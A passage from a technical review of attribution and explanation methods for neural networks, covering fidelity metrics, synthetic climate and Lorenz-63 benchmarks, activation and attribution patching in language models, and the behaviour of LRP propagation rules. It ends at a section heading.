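The tests would cause less trouble if they agreed in practice, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the order in which another of them ranks the same two explanations. Their example has four features, each either present or absent. The output is 20 when all four are present, and adding a feature never lowers it. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which it is. Three candidate explanations then get these results, where sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's two highest-scored features:

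| Explanation (scores of the four features) | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each test. A beats B on infidelity, but B beats both A and C on sufficiency, and C beats B on comprehensiveness. The rankings change because the features interact. Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 12 points, more than removing any other single feature, but features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, while features 2 and 3 alone produce 7.

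Shanklin and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for a single correct test of fidelity, because a list of scores has no single meaning. It can be read as a prediction of changes, a ranking, or a selection, and each of these is a different claim. They think the claim to test has to be chosen according to the purpose of the explanation.

In American consumer credit, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing those reasons. It divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among groups of related features, then reports the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, this amounts to ranking the notices by one fidelity test. But an applicant who wants to reapply would rather know which changes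 would get the loan approved, and the groups with the largest shares don't necessarily show that.

A "high fidelity" result on one test means little unless the reader knows which test and which replacement values the paper used. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, concluded in 2025 that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

In *Neural network attribution methods for problems in geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) point out a further weakness of deletion tests. A researcher can see which of several methods makes the output fall fastest, but not how fast it would have fallen under the best possible ranking, so even the best of those methods may be poor.

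### Synthetic climate benchmarks

Mamalakis and colleagues therefore built a problem with a known answer. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature anomalies (departures from the seasonal average) at 458 grid points, using the spatial correlations of real observations. They then invented a climate that responds to each map by adding up one local function per grid point:

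$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}), \qquad C_i(0) = 0$$

Each $C_i$ consists of straight-line pieces with random slopes that are similar at neighbouring grid points. Because the grid points don't interact, the contribution of grid point $i$ relative to a baseline of zero is simply $C_i(x_i)$. A network with six hidden layers, trained on 900,000 of the maps, explained slightly over 99% of the variance in the response on the remaining 100,000, compared with 65% for a linear regression.

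Mamalakis and colleagues then correlated each method's heatmap with the map of true contributions. Integrated gradients, input times gradient, the basic LRP rule and occlusion had average correlations of about 0.8. The gradient averaged close to zero, as expected of a method that measures sensitivity. An LRP rule that propagates only positive contributions did worse than the basic rule and gave every grid point the same sign as the prediction.

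The correlation of 0.8 measures how well the network and integrated gradients together recover the invented climate, so it is an imperfect measure of how faithfully integrated gradients explains the network. Because $F$ is a sum of local functions, its gradient with respect to $x_i$ depends only on $x_i$, and integrating that gradient from zero gives exactly $C_i(x_i)$. Integrated gradients applied to $F$ itself would therefore score 1. The shortfall must come almost entirely from the network, which predicts $F$ well but divides the contributions differently among correlated grid points. The linear regression confirms this. Weight times value explains a linear model exactly, yet its heatmaps correlated with the truth at only about 0.55, because the model itself was wrong. Even a perfect explanation of the network would score lower wherever the network departs from the invented climate.

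The benchmark also favours attribution about as much as a nonlinear problem can, because it contains none of the feature interactions that make one score per feature inadequate. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the best methods might perform worse when features interact.

The same three researchers tested convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, in a second benchmark. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained one on pictures of circular and square frames to say which shape covered more pixels. It was right more than 99% of the time. In the true explanation for the answer "circles", every pixel of a circle counts in favour and every pixel of a square counts against. Typical correlations with this truth were:

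| Method | Correlation with the true explanation |
|---|---|
| Composite LRP (different rules in different layers) | 0.8–0.9 |
| Integrated gradients, input times gradient, basic LRP | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP with positive contributions only | 0.1–0.2 |

Integrated gradients did worse mainly because its heatmaps were noisy, and the positive-only rule did worse because it didn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against that class. However, the network's accuracy doesn't show that it uses all the pixels of a frame equally. It might recognise squares by their corners. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the corners, and a smooth one would be wrong.

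One experiment in the study avoids this difficulty because it needs no true explanation. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases in the first layer to compensate, so that the network gave exactly the same answers as before. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. Input times gradient, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and most of the LRP rules stopped giving the frames any credit, and mostly highlighted the pixels around their edges. The network's decisions had not changed at all. (For integrated gradients, moving the baseline to −1 as well would have restored the original scores.)

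### The Lorenz-63 study

Higgs and colleagues took a system with strong interactions and let its equations supply the answer. Lorenz-63 is a much simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10\,(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x\,(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}\,z$$

Roughly, $x$ is how fast the fluid turns over, $y$ is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and $z$ is the distortion of the vertical temperature profile. Over time the state traces a butterfly shape. It circles in one wing for a while, passes through the region between the wings, and then either crosses to the other wing or returns. Small differences there determine which wing it enters next.

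The emulator, the network that imitates the equations, has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU units. It predicts the state 0.25 time units ahead in one step, while a conventional solver takes 25 steps. On test data, its $R^2$ was 0.9999 and its typical error after normalisation was 0.67%.

Higgs and colleagues calculated, from the equations alone, how a tiny change in each variable now alters each variable 0.25 time units later. This gives a three-by-three table of true derivatives $J$, where $J_{oi}$ is the effect of input $i$ on output $o$. They then put these derivatives, in place of the network's, into the formulas of three families of explanation:

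| Family | Methods tested | Reference from the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient | $J_{oi}(x)$ |
| Attribution with an implicit baseline | Input times gradient, three LRP rules | $x_i\, J_{oi}(x)$ |
| Attribution with an explicit baseline | Integrated gradients, Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) | $(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 J_{oi}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$ |

Across 500 states, with nine scores for each, every family of methods agreed best with its own reference. The correlation between the magnitudes of the scores and those of the matching reference was 0.86 to 0.99, except for the LRP rule that passes on only positive contributions. With another family's reference, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. Sign agreement distinguished much less well between references, at 0.90 to 1.00 for the matching reference and 0.65 to 0.76 for another. Higgs and colleagues explain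 that the equations fix the sign of each derivative, and all three references take their signs from these derivatives.

Someone who used the wrong reference could therefore reject a good explanation, and the physics does not define a single correct measure of how important $y$ is. The gradient is the emulator's exact sensitivity, so when it differs from $J$, the emulator's slopes differ from those of the real system. The high matched correlations mostly show how well the emulator learned the physics, and they give no reason to prefer one family's formula to another's.

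The most surprising result is that the explanations tended to agree least with the physics inside the wings, where the emulator forecast best. Higgs and colleagues measured how unevenly the system stretches small errors at each state by dividing the largest stretching factor of $J$ by the smallest. For six of the seven methods, the mismatch with the matching reference shrank as this ratio grew, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The forecast error, however, grew with the ratio.

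Higgs and colleagues' explanation is that training penalises wrong forecasts, not wrong slopes. Inside a wing, neighbouring states stay close together, so a network can forecast fairly accurately even when its slopes are quite wrong. Between the wings, neighbouring states soon diverge, and a network that responded to the wrong differences would make large errors. Training therefore forces it to learn the dominant direction of growth there. Its forecasts are still worse in that region because chaos magnifies whatever error remains.

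This is plausible, but the rank correlation between forecast error and uneven stretching was only 0.23, so "forecasts best" describes a tendency. The measure of mismatch may also understate errors in the central region, because it compares the direction of two sets of scores. When one large effect dominates both sets, errors in the smaller effects hardly alter the result. Whatever the mechanism, an $R^2$ of 0.9999 did not guarantee correct derivatives.

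Nobody has the exact equations for real weather models, but forecasting centres have approximate derivatives from conventional physics-based models. Higgs and colleagues review two comparisons with mixed results. Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that an AI model and a physical model traced the intensification of the storm Xynthia to the same narrow filament of moisture. Tian and colleagues (2026) found that the AI model GraphCast overestimated sensitivity to moisture by a factor of ten, although its derivatives were numerically exact.

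### Predicting interventions inside language models

In the synthetic climate and in Lorenz-63, the known answer is about the system that the network imitates. In a language model, researchers can get an answer about the network itself by changing one internal component and recording the effect.

The method is called activation patching. It needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way, for example with two names swapped. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, overwrites one component's activation $a$ (its output values) with the activation $a'$ from the second prompt, and lets the later layers recompute. If $L$ is some number read from the model's output, the component's effect is

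$$c = L(a') - L(a)$$

Both activations come from real prompts, so patching disrupts the model less than setting them to zero, although the patched combination may still be one that no prompt would produce. Patching also takes a lot of compute, because every component needs its own run.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a single backward pass, by assuming that the output changes in proportion to the activation:

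$$\hat c = (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

This is input times gradient with the second prompt as the point of comparison. Relevance patching (RelP), from Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$ that LRP computes on its way back through the network:

$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}} = (a' - a)^\top \rho$$

For a plain ReLU network and the basic LRP rule, $\rho$ would equal the gradient. But language models also contain smooth activation functions and normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. RelP treats the rescaling factor as a constant and makes similar simplifications elsewhere, so its coefficients differ from the gradient.

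Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both estimates on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They correlated the estimates with activation patching results on 100 pairs of prompts. Each cell of the table gives attribution patching first and RelP second. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers move information between words, and MLP layers process each position separately.

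| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
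| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large its estimate was good where the other method's was useless. This is probably the best evidence that LRP can predict what a network does. Results were weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where even RelP's best correlation of 0.62 accounts for under two fifths of the variance in the true effects. All eight models are small by current standards, and the task uses only one sentence pattern with a one-word answer.

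In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the scores to pick out a circuit, a small part of the model that should perform a task by itself. The task was making verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M. They replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations and calculated the share of performance that survived:

$$\frac{L(\text{circuit}) - L(\text{nothing})}{L(\text{whole model}) - L(\text{nothing})}$$

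where "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. Circuits from RelP did about as well as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps for each estimate.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The error ran from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2, one attention head with a known role in the name task ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching.

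They trace the error to curvature. If $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, then

$$c = \hat c + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Attribution patching uses only the first-order estimate $\hat c$ and omits the higher-order terms. Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component, so corrections based on the component alone don't work. Adding the second-order term usually helps. For GPT-2 on the name task, this correction cut the error from 18% to 12%, and applying it in five smaller steps cut the error to 3%. For Pythia-410M on the same task, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47% because the patch was too large.

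Integrated gradients along the path from $a$ to $a'$ also reached an error of 3% for GPT-2. By completeness, its estimate should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But for Pythia-410M on the name task, the error stayed near 18% when the number of steps rose from 10 to 35, so something other than step size must be causing it. On factual recall, every correction that Zhang and Wang tried left errors above 30%. They did not test RelP because it scores components at a different level of detail.

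The errors seem to be concentrated in a few components and to repeat across sets of prompts. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Minxing Zheng found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, and that errors on one set of prompts strongly predicted errors on another. A researcher can therefore measure a few components exactly and use the results to correct the estimates.

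However, the accuracy of attribution patching on one model is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied both kinds of patching to models that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. In GR00T N1.7, attribution patching's estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.946. In $\pi_{0.5}$, it predicted that "directional" perturbations would have the largest positive effect of all the types tested, but their true effect was negative.

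*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared RelP with a version of integrated gradients on six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Both methods are meant to approximate activation patching, yet the average rank correlation between their scores for the same example was only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the integrated gradients circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

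This limits how accurate both can be. If two rankings each correlate with a third at $r$, they must correlate with each other at $2r^2 - 1$ or more. Two methods that each correlated with the true effects at 0.9 would therefore correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. Since these two correlate at only 0.36, at least one of them can correlate with the true effects at no more than about 0.82, and Li and Subramani's comparison alone doesn't show which.

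## How much does the choice of propagation rule change the result?

In the benchmark with circular and square frames, a composite of several LRP rules came much closer to the true explanation than the rule that passes on only positive contributions. Both were tested on the same network and pictures. LRP is a family of methods that can differ in which inputs they identify as important and even in whether they count an input for or against the output.

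### The rules on a single unit

Suppose a unit has inputs $x = (3, 2)$, weights $w = (2, -2)$ and no bias. The inputs contribute $z_1 = 6$ and $z_2 = -4$, which add up to $z = 2$. The unit has relevance $R = 2$ to pass on.

LRP-0 divides the relevance in proportion to the contributions, so the scores are 6 and −4. Both are larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided, and they grow as the contributions come closer to cancelling. With contributions of 6 and −5.9 and the same relevance of 2, the scores would be 120 and −118. If every layer of a ReLU network uses LRP-0, a unit's relevance shrinks along with the sum of its contributions, which prevents this growth. That no longer holds when the layers above use another rule.

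The epsilon rule enlarges the denominator slightly:

$$R_i = \frac{z_i}{z + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z)}\,R$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the scores are 4.8 and −3.2. They add up to 1.6, so 0.4 of the relevance reaches neither input. A tiny $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero, while a larger one also reduces the relevance passed back through units whose contributions nearly cancel.

The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions:

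$$R_i = \frac{z_i + \gamma z_i^+}{\sum_k \left(z_k + \gamma z_k^+\right)}\,R$$

Here $z_i^+$ equals $z_i$ if the contribution is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, the 6 counts as 12, the new sum is 8, and the scores are 3 and −1.

The alpha-beta rule handles the two signs separately:

$$R_i = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_i^+}{\sum_k z_k^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_i^-}{\sum_k z_k^-}\right) R, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

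where $z_i^-$ is the negative part. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the positive contributions share twice the relevance and the negative ones share minus once the relevance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, negative contributions get nothing. This positive-only rule, also called $z^+$, is the limit of the gamma rule as $\gamma$ grows, and it was the exception among the LRP rules in the Lorenz-63 study too.

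| Rule | Score of the +6 input | Score of the −4 input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 4.8 | −3.2 | 1.6 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The alpha-beta rule conserves relevance only at units that have contributions of both signs. If a unit has no negative contributions and $\alpha = 2$, it passes on twice the relevance it received. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, give an example in which such a unit turns a relevance of 12 into 24, and the relevance of the inputs totals 18 for an output of 6. Their version of the rule avoids this by giving the positive contributions at such units a total equal to the relevance received.

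### Mixing rules by layer

Most image studies use a composite scheme, with different rules in different layers. A common one applies the epsilon rule to the fully connected layers near the output and the gamma rule to the convolutional layers below them. In the first layer, where the inputs are pixels, it uses a rule designed for bounded inputs.

One reason to replace LRP-0 in the lower layers is that its heatmaps are sensitive to noise. When Gibaru and Nyiri added imperceptible noise to photographs, the LRP-0 heatmaps of the image classifier VGG-16 changed by 1.5%, while those of three other rules changed by about 0.1% or less. LRP-0 scores can jump whenever a ReLU switches on or off, and the added noise switched a median of 176 ReLUs.

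The result depends heavily on $\gamma$. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) joined four photographs into a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive relevance for a class fell on the photograph of that class. The share expected by chance is a quarter. For two classifiers, the heatmaps located the right photograph poorly when $\gamma$ was 0.01 or less, and well when it was 0.25 or higher (0.25 is the usual value).

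Their explanation makes this success less impressive. Near the output, relevance already has roughly the right location and sign. A rule that suppresses negative contributions preserves those signs back to the input, so the pixel map's accuracy comes from the last layers. Rao and colleagues point out that such maps leave out the negative contributions in between, which are part of the network's computation.

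### Deep Taylor decomposition

The usual theoretical argument for these rules is deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015). It starts from the fact that a linear function's value is its slope times the distance from a point where the function is zero. If $\tilde{x}$ is such a point, called a root point, then

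$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

and each term is the relevance of one input. The root point does the same job as the baseline in integrated gradients, except that every unit has its own and the user normally never sees it.

For the unit above, the sum is zero wherever the two inputs are equal. Working backward from the scores gives the point with which each rule compares the input (3, 2):

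- LRP-0 compares it with (0, 0).
- Alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ compares it with (1, 1).
- Gamma with $\gamma = 1$ compares it with (1.5, 1.5).
- The positive-only rule compares it with (2, 2). The second input is 2 at both points, so it gets no relevance.
- The epsilon rule compares it with (0.6, 0.4), where the sum is 0.4 and not zero. This is the relevance that went missing.

Another rule, $w^2$, uses the nearest root point, (2.5, 2.5), and gives each input a score of 1. The second input contributes negatively to the output, but its score is positive because its weight is negative and its value is lower than at the root point.

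Any two scores that add up to 2 correspond to some root point. Scores of 100 and −98, for example, correspond to (−47, −47). ReLU outputs are never negative, which rules out that point, but infinitely many others remain. The existence of a root point is therefore weak evidence in favour of a rule.

Deep Taylor Decomposition repeats this step layer by layer down to the input, treating each unit's relevance as a function of the layer below and expanding that function around a root point. Some reviewers have cited this theory in calling LRP "trustworthy and robust". Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined whether the theory supports that claim.

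In a ReLU network, the expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the network applies the same weights. These regions can be tiny, and Sixt and Landgraf proved that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge them. They then considered how the root points behave when the input moves slightly:

- If the root points stay fixed, the whole procedure reduces to the network's gradient times the distance from the root point. With a root point of zero, this is input times gradient, so the layered construction adds nothing to the gradient it was meant to improve on.
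- If the root points move with the input, the result contains an additional term at each layer that depends on how fast they move. The theory puts no limit on that term, so "any explanation could be justified".

Software skips the search for root points by assuming that each unit's relevance is its activation times a constant. Sixt and Landgraf calculated the implied root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network with random weights and ten units per layer. For the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, a requirement for lying in the same region. For 13.85% of the root points, the network's output was exactly the same as for the input, so comparing the input with them cannot explain the output. These results are enough to refute a guarantee, but they don't show how often the assumption fails in trained networks.

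### When the later layers stop mattering

A heatmap for "cat" and a heatmap for "dog" should differ if they explain the network's reasons for each class. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) shows why some propagation rules produce nearly the same heatmap for both.

One step of LRP multiplies the relevance of a layer by a matrix whose entries are the fractions that each unit passes to each unit below. Under the positive-only rule, no entry is negative. Suppose that a network has two units per layer and that every step uses the matrix

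$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let all the relevance for "cat" start at the first unit, and all the relevance for "dog" at the second:

| Steps backward | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each step replaces the two vectors with weighted averages of the same two columns, so the vectors move closer together. After five steps the heatmaps are nearly identical, although they had nothing in common at the start.

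Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens for any sequence of non-negative matrices that settles towards a limit, provided that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $C = c\,d^\top$. For any starting relevance $v$,

$$C v = (d^\top v)\,c$$

so the result always points in the direction $c$, and $v$ affects only its size. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which removes even that difference. The last layer, which decides between the classes, then has no visible effect on the explanation.

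Negative entries can prevent this. If the matrix has 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, the gap between the two vectors doubles at each step. That preserves the difference between classes, but it also magnifies noise. Sixt and colleagues found that large values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ made the heatmaps noisy.

To measure the effect in real networks, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers, did so again with different random numbers, and propagated both vectors backward. At each layer they calculated the cosine similarity:

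$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, so propagation has removed any difference between their starting directions. The test used 200 images, with five random vectors per image, on VGG-16, the deeper classifier ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network.

Nearly all the methods with modified backward rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99. Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity for the positive-only rule was within a millionth of 1. The common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ also converged, although it passes on negative relevance. LRP-0 did not converge, and neither did DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference input. Integrated gradients does not have this problem because it uses the ordinary gradient.

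Composite schemes help only partly. If the fully connected layers use LRP-0, the relevance they pass down still depends on the class, but the convolutional layers below produce the fine detail in much the same way for every class. In Sixt and Landgraf's example, the final convolutional layer has an 8-by-8 grid of positions, and the class can brighten or darken each of the 64 areas but cannot change the pattern inside them. In ResNet-50, the composite scheme did not prevent the convergence even at the coarse scale.

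This problem is easy to miss because standard test photographs usually contain one object, so a heatmap that outlines the object looks right for whichever class the network predicts. It may be harmless in some applications. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features predict the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

Gibaru and Nyiri confirmed the pattern on VGG-16 in November 2026. For 50 photographs, they made one heatmap for the predicted class and another for the runner-up, ranked the pixels in each by absolute relevance, and compared the rankings. They also measured fidelity on 200 photographs by blurring square patches, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. The fidelity score is the area between the two output curves, so higher is better, and a random heatmap scored −0.001.

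| Rule | Rank correlation between the two classes | Fidelity score | Share of output left with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.76 | 0.053 | 92% |
| Positive-only | 1.00 | 0.431 | 16% |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.431 | 32% |
| Alpha-beta, weights set by each unit's activity | 1.00 | 0.419 | 10% |

Two versions of another rule, which balances relevance across all layers at once, also had a correlation of 1.00. Some overlap is natural because the runner-up is often a similar class, but the LRP-0 result shows that the network's gradients for the two classes differ.

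LRP-0, the only rule whose heatmaps clearly depended on the class, had by far the worst fidelity score. Its scores alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, so they largely cancel within a patch. The blurring test gives higher scores to heatmaps that cover the object, and blurring a dog's head presumably lowers the network's scores for several breeds together. The high scores in the table are therefore good evidence that the positive-only rule finds the region the network needs, but not that it explains why the network chose one breed over another.

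### Randomisation checks

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more general check in 2018. A researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and makes a new heatmap after each step. If the output changes but the heatmap stays the same, the heatmap cannot faithfully explain the output.

According to Sixt and colleagues, the original study reported that only guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed the randomisation check. When they ran the check, the rules that converged in the cosine test also failed. Some of these rules' heatmaps stayed almost identical even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. For the positive-only rule, randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map but left the pattern intact, as would happen with a rank-one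 matrix.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, who helped introduce LRP, and colleagues object to using such checks to evaluate explanations. A pass is weak evidence, since a heatmap of fresh random noise would also pass, as it changes completely every time. A good heatmap also should not be expected to change completely, because randomising the upper layers leaves the image and the activations of the lower layers unchanged. Input times gradient, for example, still multiplies by the same pixel values.

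The amount of change is therefore a poor way to rank methods. The composite heatmaps for VGG-16 did change under randomisation, but mostly by rescaling coarse areas. A heatmap that stays the same when the output layer is random is still flawed despite these objections.

A simpler check is to change the answer or question being explained and see whether the heatmap changes. Arras and colleagues reported that deep Taylor explanations were free of this problem on a benchmark of images paired with questions. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the work and found that positive-only heatmaps looked the same for the right answer, a wrong answer and a different question about the same image.

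### The same function written differently

Two networks can compute the same output for every input through different intermediate steps. An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives any two such networks the same scores. Gradients and integrated gradients have this property because they depend only on the function the network computes. LRP-0 also has it on plain ReLU networks, where it equals input times gradient, but most other LRP rules do not.

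The positive-only rule can even credit an input that has no effect. For non-negative inputs, the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

is just $x_1$. At $(1, 3)$ the two hidden units have values of 4 and 3, and the output is 1. The positive-only rule sends all of this to the first hidden unit, which divides it in the ratio 1 to 3. So $x_1$ gets 0.25 and $x_2$ gets 0.75, although changing $x_2$ to any other non-negative value would leave the output at 1. LRP-0 gives the correct scores of 1 and 0. Rao and colleagues report the same failure in image classifiers, where a suitably rewritten network can give high relevance to pixels that cannot influence the output.

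This matters in practice because researchers often rewrite networks before applying LRP. Many image classifiers, for example, contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations. Researchers can merge such a layer with its neighbour or convert it into a small convolution, and the relevance may differ even though every prediction stays the same.

Products cause a similar problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where it equals 24. The LRP rule for a product divides its relevance equally between the two factors. If the network first calculates $x_1 x_2$ and then multiplies by $x_3$, the factor $x_3$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it starts with $x_2 x_3$, then $x_1$ gets the 12.

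| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP on $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP on $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fall in the output when that input alone goes to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

You et al. then trained two small networks on images of handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and differed only in the order in which they multiplied three matrices. LRP heatmaps from the two versions correlated at 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical results. The researchers also deleted one pixel at a time and compared the effects with the scores. The correlations were 0.07 and −0.07 for LRP on the two versions, and −0.37 for integrated gradients. Making the scores independent of multiplication order removes an arbitrary influence on them, but does not ensure that they predict the effects of deleting pixels.

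### Rules for attention layers

Products are central to transformers, the networks behind modern language models. An attention layer gives each word a weighted average of vectors from the other words, $O = AV$, where $A$ contains the attention weights and $V$ the vectors, called values. The network also calculates $A$ from the words, using the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. A word can therefore affect the output through the values or through the attention weights.

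CP-LRP (Ali and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead sends half through the values and half through the attention weights, and then continues through the softmax.

They derive their rules from deep Taylor decomposition, which leaves them a lot of freedom. For softmax, they expand around the actual input and let a bias term absorb part of the relevance. For normalisation layers, they expand around zero, because expanding around the actual input would leave nearly all the relevance in the bias term. Both choices are sensible, but they are based on what works in practice rather than on the theory.

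You et al. compared the two methods on BERT, an older language model, using two text datasets, SST and IMDB. They correlated each word's score with the effect of deleting that word alone (leave-one-out). They also deleted words cumulatively, starting with either the most or the least relevant.

| Test | SST: CP-LRP | SST: AttnLRP | IMDB: CP-LRP | IMDB: AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with leave-one-out (high is good) | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
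| Least relevant words first (high is good) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 3.73 | 3.72 |
| Most relevant words first (low is good) | 0.22 | 0.05 | −3.02 | −2.64 |
| Difference between the two orders (high is good) | 0.79 | 0.83 | 6.75 | 6.36 |

On SST, CP-LRP predicts the effects of single deletions much better than AttnLRP, but AttnLRP is better at finding the words whose joint removal lowers the output. On IMDB, CP-LRP leads on every measure, although You et al. say in their introduction that it lags on the cumulative tests.

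They suspect that the softmax rule causes the difference. It uses the slope at the current input, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a whole word is removed. When they switched off the rule one layer at a time, most of CP-LRP's advantage came from the middle and later layers, which supports this explanation.

Achtibat and colleagues got the opposite result with a larger model. On a cumulative test using IMDB reviews and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, AttnLRP scored 2.50 and CP-LRP scored 1.72. For an image transformer, the scores were 6.19 and 2.53, but nearly all of that difference came from the rule used in the linear layers rather than the attention rule. AttnLRP was using the gamma rule in those layers, and CP-LRP the epsilon rule. With the gamma rule, CP-LRP scored 6.06.

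### Justifying and reporting a rule

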